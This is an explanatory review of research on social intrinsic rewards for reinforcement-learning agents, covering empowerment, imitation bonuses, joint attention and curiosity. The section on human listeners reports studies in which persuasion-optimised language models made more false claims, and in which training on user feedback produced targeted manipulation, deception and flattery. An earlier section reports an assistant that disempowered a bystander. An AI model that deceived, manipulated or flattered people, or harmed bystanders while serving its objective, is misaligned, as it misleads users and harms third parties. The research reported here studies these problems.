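In a flock of 100 agents, 99 acted to raise the empowerment of the remaining one, the leader. The leader gained control and moved against the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their freedom to choose a direction. As with the game characters, a program calculated the agents' actions from a known model of the world, so the results don't show what agents would learn by trial and error.

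### Helping one agent can harm another

An altruistic agent can also harm someone outside its objective. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained an assistant to help a simulated user on a five-by-five grid that also contained a bystander. One version of the assistant earned reward for raising the user's empowerment. Another inferred where the user was going and earned reward for helping it get there. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have with an assistant that acted at random.

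Yang and colleagues tested four sets of abilities, with 100 random layouts for each. The assistant that raised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities. The assistant that inferred goals did so in 49% to 96%. It reached 96% when it could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. They suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. With the same abilities, the assistant that raised empowerment had its lowest rate, 27%, perhaps because its calculations already allowed for a bystander moving at random.

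The researchers count any drop in empowerment, however small, so a rate near 50% could arise even if the assistant helped bystanders as often as it harmed them. The 96% figure is much harder to explain this way.

The assistant caused some of the harm by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. An influence reward might have led the assistant to free the bystander, since freeing a trapped agent changes its behaviour a lot.

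Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer of its goals. A designer still has to decide how much the bystander should count, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

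### When the listener is a person

Someone who takes advice from a language model is in a similar position to B, but may never find out whether the advice was right. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when designers select a model's replies for their effect on people's opinions. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults said how much they agreed with political statements before and after a conversation. In the main conditions, they talked to a model instructed to persuade them.

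For the second experiment, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a network that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This score works much like an influence reward, but it is based on changes in opinions rather than actions and rewards change in only one direction. The researchers used it only to select replies, not to retrain the model that wrote them.

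With open-source models, this selection increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. A small model's total effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The gain was smaller for commercial models, at 0.63 points on average. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

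The false claims seem to have been a side effect of selection that rewarded changing people's opinions, whether with true claims or false ones. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that led them to make more claims also tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

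In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. But the researchers did not test whether people would learn to distrust a model that kept misleading them.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 difficult reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

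With this feedback, people trusted the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one, which was always wrong, 21% of the time. Without it, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Jones and colleagues concluded that a model's track record affected its persuasiveness only when people had feedback. Feedback helped people learn to discount bad advice, as the reward for apples does for B. However, people had only five conversations in which to learn, and they may be harder to mislead on subjects they know well.

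There is some evidence that people do become more sceptical. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders who earned money for succeeding. These figures include people who would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. The model became less persuasive over the quiz, but the participants knew from the start that their partner's advice might be unhelpful.

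Knowing about a persuader's motives does not always protect people from harmful influence. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when people were told that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

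The same openness to persuasion can help people. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. The effect was much smaller when the AI was instructed to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments.

Language models can also learn persuasion by trial and error. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made a small model better at persuading another model. The small model also became better at persuading two models it had not practised on, so it had not just learned one model's weaknesses.

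A model trained to win users' approval has a similar incentive, since it earns reward by affecting the ratings people give it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training on feedback from simulated users led to harmful behaviour targeted at particular users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a decision not to train a chatbot directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings, partly because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. The model could therefore have learned to flatter them.

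Users may give lower ratings to a more reliable assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an assistant. The version that best resisted pressure to switch to a wrong answer got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. However, a version made more flattering than the standard one did not get significantly higher ratings, and people's final writing was about equally good with all four.

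## What happens when agents are rewarded for copying?

An imitation bonus rewards an agent for doing what another agent did, whereas in imitation learning a developer trains a network directly on recorded demonstrations. Suppose agent B steps left at a fork. In imitation learning, the training program uses a recording of that step to adjust agent A's network so that "left" becomes more probable at that fork, and A doesn't have to act or earn anything. With an imitation bonus, A chooses an action and gets extra points if it matches B's. A has to find the matching action by trial and error before the bonus can teach it anything, which could take a long time if the action is complicated. But only the bonus gives A a continuing reason to watch others, because imitation learning, like an auxiliary loss, doesn't reward any action.

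Some methods combine imitation with other training signals. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), the learner gets a substitute for the true task reward, based on how its behaviour differs from an expert's recorded behaviour, plus an intrinsic reward for exploring. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the task reward and adds a penalty to the training loss, so agents earn no reward for copying. The program compares the agents' proposed actions with those of a policy learned from demonstrations, and the penalty pushes each agent's network towards whichever action is estimated to be better.

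### What counts as a copy?

A designer who wants to add an imitation bonus has to define which actions count as copying and earn the bonus. Suppose A and B are facing each other and B steps to its own left. A could copy B by stepping to its own left, which would take it the opposite way across the grid, by stepping in the same compass direction as B, or by reaching the same tree as B by another route.

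Researchers call it mimicry when a learner copies a movement, and emulation when it copies the movement's result. *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018) gives the example of a tennis coach, who might demonstrate a backhand or ask the learner to hit the right-hand corner of the court with any shot. Emulation works even if the coach and learner have different bodies, but the learner must already know enough shots to have a chance of hitting the corner.

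Mimicry is harder when bodies differ, a difficulty researchers call the correspondence problem. It also affects speech. Triesch (2013) points out in *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* that a child's vocal tract produces vowels at a different pitch from an adult's, so a good copy sounds different from the original.

The designer also has to decide whom A should copy, since a neighbour that is good at finding apples may be bad at avoiding the beam. Another choice is how long after B's act a match still counts. If the window is too short, A gets no reward for slow but accurate copies, and if it is too long, almost anything A does will match something B did.

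### How large a bonus makes a bad example win?

Suppose a learner must choose between an apple tree that yields 0.6 points on average and a pear tree that yields 0.4. A poor demonstrator picks the pear tree 80% of the time. The learner chooses before it sees what the demonstrator does this time, and earns a bonus b if they match. Its average total rewards are:

apple tree: 0.6 + 0.2b

pear tree: 0.4 + 0.8b

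The pear tree gives more total reward when 0.6b > 0.2, or b > 1/3. Above that value, a learner that maximises its total reward always picks the worse tree, even though the demonstrator picks the better one 20% of the time.

In general, let q be how often the demonstrator picks the worse option. That option earns the bonus with probability q, and the better one earns it with probability 1 − q. The advantage in bonuses is therefore b × (2q − 1), and the worse option wins when this exceeds the gap in payoffs:

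b > payoff gap / (2q − 1)

| How often the demonstrator picks the pear tree | Bonus above which the learner does too |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none is large enough |
| 60% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

A consistently bad demonstrator is therefore more harmful than an erratic one. With more than two options, 2q − 1 becomes how often the demonstrator picks the worse option minus how often it picks the better one.

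The threshold changes if the learner sees the demonstrator's choice before making its own. Following the demonstrator then guarantees the bonus, so the learner follows it to the pear tree whenever b is above 0.2, however often the demonstrator goes there. Such a learner averages 0.44 points from the trees, compared with 0.6 if it ignored the demonstrator.

A good demonstrator has the opposite effect. If it picks the apple tree 80% of the time, a bonus of 1/3 doubles the learner's advantage from choosing that tree, from 0.2 to 0.4, which should make the right choice easier to learn.

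One compromise is to start with a large bonus and reduce it over time, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes for intrinsic rewards in general. In the example, the apple tree becomes the better choice again once b falls below 1/3. But the learner may not find this out unless it keeps trying the apple tree occasionally.

### Copying how cooperative another agent is

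*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a copying reward to encourage cooperation. The researchers started from tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. A game like Cleanup has no single move that means "cooperate", so the researchers rewarded agents for matching how well another agent treated the group, rather than for copying its exact movements.

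One agent in each group, the innovator, learned only from the task reward. The others, called imitators, also received this reward:

imitation reward = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

N is a score for how nice an agent has been recently. If the innovator scores 3, an imitator that scores either 1 or 5 gets a reward of −4, so imitators are penalized for being nicer than the innovator as well as for being less nice.

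In one version, the researchers wrote the niceness score by hand. In Cleanup, the score counted how often an agent had removed waste, with a removal 14 steps ago given about half the weight of one now. In Harvest, agents scored higher for eating apples that had other apples nearby, since those grow back more easily.

In the other version, a network learned to predict how much each of the innovator's actions would raise or lower an imitator's future reward. The program then used the same network to score the imitator's own actions. This works only if the two agents have the same observations, actions and payoffs.

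A two-player game called Coins shows why copying might make the innovator less selfish. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins and the imitator responds by taking one of the innovator's, the innovator gains 1 and then loses 2. Taking the imitator's coin is therefore not worthwhile when the chance of retaliation is above one half.

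Both versions did better than selfish agents in Coins, though neither matched an earlier method that planned ahead using separately trained cooperative and selfish policies. They also did better in Cleanup and Harvest, where one innovator played with four imitators. In one Cleanup episode, the innovator regularly went to clean the river and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, selfish agents had eaten most of the apples by a tenth of the way through the episode, which was also the average time at which they collected an apple. At an even pace, the average would have been halfway through, and groups with imitators came closer to this.

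The imitators with the learned niceness score also had a training loss that kept their policies similar to the innovator's. In Cleanup, agents with this loss and no imitation reward did no better than selfish agents. They had learned to behave like the innovator in general, but did not respond to what it did in a particular episode, so the innovator had no reason to cooperate. The imitation reward alone helped, but less consistently.

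Eccles and colleagues then took an innovator that had learned to cooperate and continued training several copies of it together, without imitators. The copies soon cleaned less and the group's reward fell. The innovator had apparently cooperated because other agents, which were rewarded for copying it, would do the same.

### Two agents can match by doing nothing

Under this formula, two agents that never do anything have equal niceness scores and get the highest possible imitation reward, which is zero. In Cleanup and Harvest, the agents still had to move to collect apples, but if the imitation reward were the only one, they could stay still.

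Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, looked for a reward that would make agents interact even without a task. They based their simulation on the perceptual crossing paradigm, an experiment in which two people each use a mouse to move along a circular track that they can't see. A person feels a buzz when crossing the other person, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other person at a set distance. All three buzzes feel the same, but when two people cross, both feel a buzz, whereas someone whose shadow is crossed feels nothing. People still spend most of their time interacting with each other.

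In the simulation, two agents moved around a circle of length 1, with each shadow 0.2 away from its owner. At each step, an agent could move 0.05 left or right or stay still. It observed only its own position, its last action, its last reward and whether it had just felt a crossing. The agents trained together in episodes of 100 steps, and the main results are averages over five runs.

The first reward was for curiosity. Each agent had a small network that predicted whether the next step would bring a crossing, with confidence p. The agent's reward was:

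1 − p if the prediction was right

pⁿ if the prediction was wrong

If n is 4, for example, a wrong prediction earns 0.66 when the network was 90% confident and 0.06 when it was 50% confident. The agent therefore gains most by finding situations where its network is confident but wrong. Agents with this reward preferred each other for a short time early in training, but not overall. They found that they could also make their networks predict wrongly by moving away from an object and coming back to it.

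The second reward was for copying. To prevent agents from earning it by doing nothing, Fernando and colleagues counted only changes, meaning moments when a crossing began or ended. The program compared the first five steps of an agent's recent history with the next five, and gave two separate rewards:

- The agent earned the reward for imitating if it stayed still while it felt a pattern of changes, and then reproduced the pattern by moving.
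- It earned the reward for being imitated if it produced a pattern by moving, and then stayed still and felt the same pattern.

Both rewards depended on the share of possible matches that occurred. Two motionless agents produce no changes and earn nothing, even if they are on top of each other. A fixed object can't earn an agent anything either, because it never causes a change while the agent is still. A moving shadow can earn the agent a limited reward.

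With these rewards, agents crossed each other far more often than they crossed anything else. They settled into very regular patterns of crossing and separating.

### Influence without exact copying

The third reward dropped the requirement for the two patterns to be the same. Each agent stored its last 20 stretches of experience, each four steps long, and measured the mutual information between the changes it felt while still and the changes it then caused by moving. Fernando and colleagues call this measure impressionability. An agent that always answered one pattern with a different one would still earn this reward, though it wouldn't be copying. A second measure, influence, was the mutual information between the agent's own movements and what it then felt. The agent earned reward for recent increases in both.

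This reward uses only the agent's own actions and observations, whereas the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues requires an agent to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. However, the program assumes that the agent can already tell which changes it caused.

In another test, the researchers kept this reward but delayed each agent's actions by two steps. To respond in time, an agent then had to anticipate what the other would do.

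| Reward | Did agents prefer each other? | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity alone | Only briefly | Leaving an object and returning to it |
| Imitating and being imitated | Yes | Very regular crossings |
| Influencing and being influenced | Yes | Less regular crossings |
| The same, with delayed actions | Yes | Moving round the circle together, with stops |

With the influence and impressionability rewards, contact between agents, counted as crossings, fell later in training. Their scores kept rising because they were responding to each other more systematically.

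The copying reward partly builds in the preference for the other agent, because it gives agents nothing for crossing a fixed object. The comparison also covers only one curiosity formula, which rewards surprise even when the agent learns nothing from it. A curiosity reward for improving predictions might have given a different result.

A final experiment is more informative because it measured something the social rewards did not directly require. In each episode, one agent received a private signal showing which half of the circle was correct. It earned 1 point for every step the other agent spent in that half and lost 1 for every step spent in the wrong half. The other agent couldn't see the signal and got no task reward.

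Without social rewards, the second agent did not cooperate. With the influence and impressionability rewards, the first agent learned to guide it to the correct half by giving it rewarding interactions there. Removing the impressionability reward did not change how often the two crossed each other in the version with no task, but it made the second agent harder to steer. The impressionability reward made the second agent a better partner, but all the task points went to the first. A less friendly partner could presumably have exploited the second agent in the same way.

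The agents in these experiments trained only with each other, and Fernando and colleagues don't expect the policies to work with unfamiliar agents. They also note that the reward requires an almost immediate response, whereas a person may be pleased to be copied much later.

### A songbird's copying reward

Some birds appear to have an internal reward for copying. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult male's song and later practises until his own song resembles it. According to *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (2025), young finches copy the adult's song poorly if researchers deplete a brain region called Area X of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026) cites recent findings that dopamine activity tracks how well a young finch sings individual syllables.

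A young songbird isn't born knowing its tutor's song, so it has to learn the standard by which it judges its own singing. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) suggest how it might do this in *Correctness is its own reward*. In their computer model, a brain circuit learns to cancel out the activity that the tutor's song causes. When the bird later sings, the correct notes cancel and the mistakes leave some activity behind, which serves as an error signal. A simple reinforcement-learning agent trained on this signal learned to copy real finch songs accurately.

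The do-nothing problem also occurs here. When Gong and colleagues disrupted the model's memory of the tutor's song, the sound that produced the least error shifted away from the song toward silence.

Triesch had anticipated this problem in a similar proposal about infants. He suggested that a child's hearing becomes tuned to its caregivers' speech, so that similar sounds are easier for the brain to encode and therefore more rewarding. But silence is even easier to encode, so under this rule a baby might never babble. His possible solutions include measuring ease of encoding relative to how much information the sound contains, adding a reward for discovering new actions, and supposing that infants also want to communicate. He presented the proposal as a hypothesis, with no model or data of his own.

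### Copying only while it helps

Another approach is to let the learner work out when copying is useful. In active imitation, the learner tracks how quickly it is improving at each skill and with each teacher, and uses this learning progress to decide what to practise and whom to copy.

Nguyen and Oudeyer tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to learn to throw a ball to different places and to set it down at different angles. It could practise alone, or mimic or emulate any of three teachers. It mostly chose the combinations of goal and method with the highest value of:

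interest = average recent progress / cost

The penalty for learning from a teacher was twice that for practising alone, so learning from a teacher had to produce twice as much progress to be equally attractive. The first teacher was good at throwing, and the other two were good at placing. But the learner misread part of the third teacher's movements, which created a correspondence problem.

Over 8,000 movements, the robot made fewer errors overall than robots that used only one method. It rarely mimicked the third teacher, but it emulated the second and third teachers equally often because they demonstrated the same results. It also practised alone more as its skills improved. A fixed bonus for matching movements would have rewarded it for copying the third teacher's movements however badly they worked.

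An agent can learn by copying another agent that isn't trying to teach it. In *CLIC* (Fournier, Colas and colleagues, 2019), a learner shared a grid with six objects and another agent, Bob, who used the objects for his own purposes. The learner rewarded itself for getting an object into a chosen state, and copied Bob when doing so helped it improve. It learned to control objects faster by watching him, and came to ignore what he did with objects it couldn't control or had already mastered. When Bob demonstrated the objects in a particular order, the learner tended to learn them in that order.

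Nguyen argues that learning progress, adjusted for cost, can be seen as a reward for interacting with teachers. This is closer to a curiosity reward than to an imitation bonus, because the learner gets nothing just for matching the teacher, and the reward fades when there is nothing left to learn. It also doesn't measure whether a skill is worth having, so a learner could be rewarded for making rapid progress at copying useless tricks.

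### Could a reward for copying explain human intelligence?

A forum post, *Imitative Reinforcement Learning as an AGI Approach*, proposes that agents might develop human-like intelligence if they were rewarded for imitating one another as well as for meeting basic needs. Its example is a baby, who can't know that speech will be useful years later but finds it rewarding to talk back to adults. The post attributes most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees to a dopamine system that rewards imitation more strongly.

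One objection in the comments is that the post cites no evidence for this difference between humans and chimpanzees. Experiments on whether people find copying rewarding could test part of the claim, but they would not show that such a reward made humans more intelligent. Another is that imitation mostly transfers software from one human to another, and AIs could copy software directly. This is a good reason for identical AIs not to imitate each other. It applies less to an AI learning from a person or from a machine with a different design.

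According to the post, machine learning was also far behind in language because it didn't learn by imitation. Language models have since become fluent largely through training on human text, which is imitation learning without a bonus for copying. Their success supports the idea that copying matters, but not that an agent has to find it rewarding. Fernando and colleagues argue that a model like ChatGPT can pass on a language it has been trained on but would not invent one, because it has no drive to be understood.

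Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) think humans do have this drive. In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, they suggest that it may have evolved partly because human infants needed care from many adults, not just their parents. As evidence, they point out that apes trained to use symbols do so mainly to get things, and don't invent new symbols for their feelings. But this doesn't show that apes lack the motivation, because they may be less able to invent symbols.

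## Must attention to others be rewarded, or is curiosity enough?

An agent has to notice what another agent is doing before it can copy or learn from it. Lee and colleagues' joint-attention reward encourages agents to attend to the same things. But in several simulations, agents came to watch or follow others without such a reward. Whether curiosity alone can produce this seems to depend on the kind of curiosity and on what else there is to look at.

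### How the joint-attention reward works

An ordinary network takes in the whole image at once, so it has no attention to compare with another agent's. Lee and colleagues built a network that concentrates on a few squares of the grid. At each step, it computes a query from its memory of the game so far, scores every square by how well the square's contents fit the query, and turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Squares with small shares have little effect on the agent's next move. The network does this four times in parallel and averages the results to produce the agent's attention map.

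Suppose the world has only four squares, containing an apple tree, a river, agent A and agent B. A puts 70% of its attention on the tree and 10% on each of the other squares. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between A's attention map and some possible maps for B.

| What B mainly attends to | B's map (tree, river, A, B) | Divergence from A's map (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The tree | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
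| The tree and the river | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The river | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Agent A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.37 |

When B attends to the river, the average of the two maps is 0.4 for the tree, 0.4 for the river and 0.1 for each agent. Each map's divergence from that average is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or 0.37 bits. The squares with the agents add nothing, because their share is the same in both maps.

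Every agent receives the same reward, which is the negative of the divergence. Agent A therefore loses reward when agent B looks away from the tree, even if A does nothing differently.

Lee and colleagues raised the weight on this reward from 0 to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps of training. Their formula counts each pair of agents twice, so if the logarithms are natural, B's interest in the river lowers each agent's reward by about 0.005 points per step at full weight. At that rate, an agent would take nearly 200 steps to lose as much as one apple is worth. A reward this small is unlikely to outweigh the task's own rewards. Its main use is probably to guide agents while they are still exploring and have no better reason to attend to one thing than another.

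Two agents could also get the highest possible joint-attention reward by spreading their attention evenly over the whole grid. They would then play badly, since they need to focus on something to collect task reward.

The attention reward takes little computation because it uses attention maps that the agents already produce to choose their moves. The influence reward, by contrast, requires the training program to run extra predictions for every action an agent might have taken.

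### Where the reward helped

Lee and colleagues tested the reward in three games of coordination on small grids, where every agent could see the whole grid:

- In Meetup, three agents had to gather at the same landmark, and the right landmark changed as they moved.
- In ColorGather, agents earned points for collecting coins of whichever colour the group had collected most.
- In StagHunt, an agent could collect berries worth 1 point each, or two agents could catch a stag worth 5 points to both. One had to stand next to the stag while the other caught it.

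They compared the joint-attention agents with three others. One was a standard agent that learned independently. Another had the new attention network but no reward for matching attention. The third used MADDPG, which evaluates each agent's action during training using information about all the agents' actions.

In StagHunt, only the joint-attention agents learned to catch stags, while all the others settled for berries. The attention maps of the joint-attention agents show both focusing on the stag and the area around it. Joint attention also improved performance in Meetup.

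In ColorGather, the reward made no difference. Agents lost nothing by picking up the wrong colour, so they could do well by collecting whatever was nearest. With or without the reward, they mostly attended to the area around themselves.

The attention network accounted for much of the improvement over older methods. Even without the joint-attention reward, agents with this network outperformed MADDPG. The fairest test of the reward therefore compares agents that all have this network, with and without the reward. In that comparison, the reward helped in two of the three games.

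Lee and colleagues also changed the games after training. When they removed the berries and left only stags, the joint-attention agents did far better than the others. But when they removed the stags, the joint-attention agents did worse than agents that had learned to ignore stags. These tests used only the best policy from each method, so they don't show how a typical agent would perform.

Lee and colleagues used a separate test, TaskList, to study learning from an expert. An agent had to complete six steps in a fixed order, starting with collecting a key and opening a door and ending with reaching a goal. It could do this alone. The researchers put two novices in the same world as an expert that had already learned the task.

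Novices with the attention network learned faster with the expert present than alone, even with no reward for joint attention. Adding the reward made them learn faster still. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward directed the novices' attention to the objects that mattered. But each novice also earned the reward for matching the other novice, who knew no more than it did. A reward for matching only the expert might have worked better.

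### Sharing attention with a stranger

Agents that train together can develop private conventions. For example, two agents might both attend to the same corner of the grid as a cue to pick the green card. Their attention would match perfectly, but an agent that trained separately would not have learned what the cue meant.

Benintendi and colleagues tested the joint-attention reward in their card game, in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. Agents with the reward always succeeded with the partner they had trained with. With a partner from a separate training run, they did no better than chance (one in five). Raising the weight on the reward from 0.0003 to 1 made no difference.

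Benintendi and colleagues' own method, MATE, described earlier, gives each agent its partner's previous attention map and uses an auxiliary loss instead of a reward. During training, the program looks ahead in the recording of a game to find which objects agent B will attend to, and when. If B will next attend to an object in d steps, that object gets a weight of ηᵈ, where η (eta) is a number below 1. Suppose η is 0.9, and B is attending to a red apple now and will attend to a green one in five steps. The weights are 1 and 0.59, which become 63% and 37% when scaled to add up to 1. The loss pushes agent A's attention towards that split.

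The reward counts only objects that matter for the task, so A gains nothing by attending to the same patch of bare ground as B. The program needs to be able to identify those objects during training.

The table compares MATE with standard agents. The first two games have a maximum score of 1, and the cooking game has its own scale.

| Game | Standard agents, usual partner | Standard agents, stranger | MATE, usual partner | MATE, stranger |
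|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing cards | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Collecting apples | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Cooking | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

In the apple game, two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples, and they had to collect each one together. MATE partners tended to attend to the same apple next, so they wasted less time. In the cooking game, only one agent knew the recipe, and the agents' fields of view overlapped for only 262 of 400 steps. MATE still had the best average score with strangers there, but its lead over the best competing method, which scored 125.3, was within the margin of error.

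Benintendi and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which were necessary in the card game. Agents did no better than chance with strangers when the researchers removed B's attention map, removed the loss that directed attention to objects, or stopped shuffling the cards' colours and positions separately for each agent during training.

The agents given the joint-attention reward had formed habits that worked only with their usual partner, so they apparently trained without shuffling. MATE agents trained that way also failed with strangers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reward for joint attention is worse than a loss, though it does show that matching attention is not enough for strangers to coordinate.

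### Matching attention is different from watching someone

The joint-attention reward can discourage an agent from looking at its partner. In the four-square example, suppose A is attending to the tree and B looks at A to find out what A is doing. B's map then differs from A's by 0.37 bits, so B loses as much reward as if it had looked at the river.

This didn't matter for Lee and colleagues' agents, because the training program compared their maps directly. In Meetup, the joint-attention agents did attend to one another, probably because their positions determined where they had to meet. MATE agents also didn't have to look at their partners, because each received its partner's map as an input.

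A child has to look at a parent to see what the parent is attending to, and then turn to the object. A child that always looked at its parent would miss the object, and one that never looked at its parent would match the parent's attention only by luck.

Psychologists sometimes use a stricter standard, under which two people share attention only if each also knows what the other is attending to. Neither method measures that knowledge. But even the simpler skill of following someone's gaze requires a child to look at other people often enough to learn from them. The child might do this because of an inborn drive to attend to people, or because any curious learner would find people interesting.

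### Would a curious child find people unaided?

Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, debated this question online. Both think that people have a general drive to explore, and that powerful artificial agents will need one too. They disagree about whether this drive would lead a learner to pay attention to people.

Byrnes thinks curiosity alone might not be enough to make an agent attend to others, because a curious agent could keep learning about trees, clouds or the arrangement of pebbles. It might not even need the outside world. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a one-line rule about their neighbours, and it produces endlessly complicated patterns. Byrnes argues that an agent could run it in its head forever and keep finding new things.

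He therefore thinks curiosity has to be combined with a drive to attend to people. The drive could be crude. For example, he suggests that a circuit in the human brainstem responds especially strongly to the sound of speech. The circuit would only have to make speech worth listening to, without understanding it, and curiosity could then lead the listener to learn what it means.

Cannell thinks that inborn detectors like this one might speed up learning a little but can't be necessary, because infants hear so much speech that any good learning system would learn to predict it. He also gives a large role to empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its future. An agent that wanted control over the world would not get stuck on Rule 110, presumably because running the rule in its head would change nothing in the world.

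On this view, children learn to influence people for the same reason they learn to control their arms and legs. What parents believe and want has a huge effect on a child's surroundings, so a child who seeks control will try to affect their beliefs and wishes. Cannell thinks the desire for social status also develops in this way, while Byrnes thinks it is at least partly inborn.

Byrnes replied that an agent can pursue only the kinds of control it knows about. He gave the example of lock picks, which might be useful in a city but would be useless weight on a mountain. Whether to carry them depends on where you will be later, and a baby knows very little about its future. Byrnes was discussing physical skills and play, but the argument also applies to people.

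Suppose a baby can shake a rattle in four ways, each of which makes a different sound. This gives it 2 bits of control. Crying either brings a parent or doesn't, which gives it at most 1 bit. If the parent will fetch whichever of 16 toys the baby points at, pointing gives it 4 bits. But the baby first has to learn to point and discover that its parent will respond. If it judges by what it already knows, the rattle seems to offer more control. It might discover the value of pointing by exploring, but this could take a long time.

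Byrnes also argued that an agent with a general drive and a few well-chosen specific rewards should learn faster and more reliably than one with the general drive alone. If so, we should expect evolution to have added some specific rewards. Cannell accepts that inborn biases can speed up learning, so he and Byrnes mostly disagree here about how much those biases matter. Cannell also treats empathy and altruism as a separate inborn component, so he doesn't think general drives explain all social behavior.

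### Curiosity about what can be learned

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a curious agent would prefer to watch things that moved as if they were alive. The agent stood in the middle of a virtual room and could only turn in place. Each quarter of the room contained one kind of movement, and the agent could see at most one kind at a time. The moving things were plain spheres, with no faces or bodies to recognise.

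In the main test, one sphere stayed still, another moved back and forth, and a third moved at random. The remaining quarter contained one of several animate behaviours:

- a sphere visited different objects in turn
- a sphere chased another
- a sphere copied another's movements after a delay
- a sphere played peekaboo by hiding when the agent looked at it and then peeking out

Each behaviour had a more predictable version and a less predictable one, making eight in total.

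The agent trained a network to predict these movements, and its reward was for learning progress. The program compared the current network with an older one, made by slowly averaging past versions:

reward = error of the older network − error of the current network

If the agent's error in predicting the chase had fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent would earn a reward of 0.3. It soon earns nothing for watching a still sphere, because both networks predict the sphere perfectly. It also earns nothing for watching random movement, because neither network can predict it.

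With this reward, the agent spent much more time watching the animate spheres than agents with other curiosity rewards did. Kim and colleagues counted how often each reward failed, meaning that the agent either showed no clear preference for the animate behaviour in the main room or became fixated on random movement in a room with three random spheres and one animate behaviour.

| Curiosity reward | No clear preference | Fixated on random movement |
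|---|---|---|
| Progress compared with a slow average | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress compared with the previous version | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Novelty | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement between several networks | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The choice of comparison mattered because two successive versions of a network are often nearly the same. The difference between them is a poor measure of whether the agent is learning, and an agent that relies on it can give up on something difficult too soon.

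These results support Cannell's view that a learner can find animate things without an inborn preference for them. They also show that the kind of curiosity matters, since rewarding prediction error led to the "noisy TV" problem in all eight cases.

However, Kim and colleagues built in some useful knowledge. The agent received the exact positions of the visible spheres, so it did not have to pick them out of an image. They also specified in advance which spheres affected each other, such as the two in a chase. They had first tried a network that predicted all the spheres together, but it failed.

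The room also contained nothing like Rule 110. The inanimate spheres were either very easy or impossible to predict, so only the animate ones were both difficult and learnable. A better test of Byrnes's objection would be whether the agent still preferred the animate spheres when the room also contained an inanimate pattern it could keep learning about for a long time.

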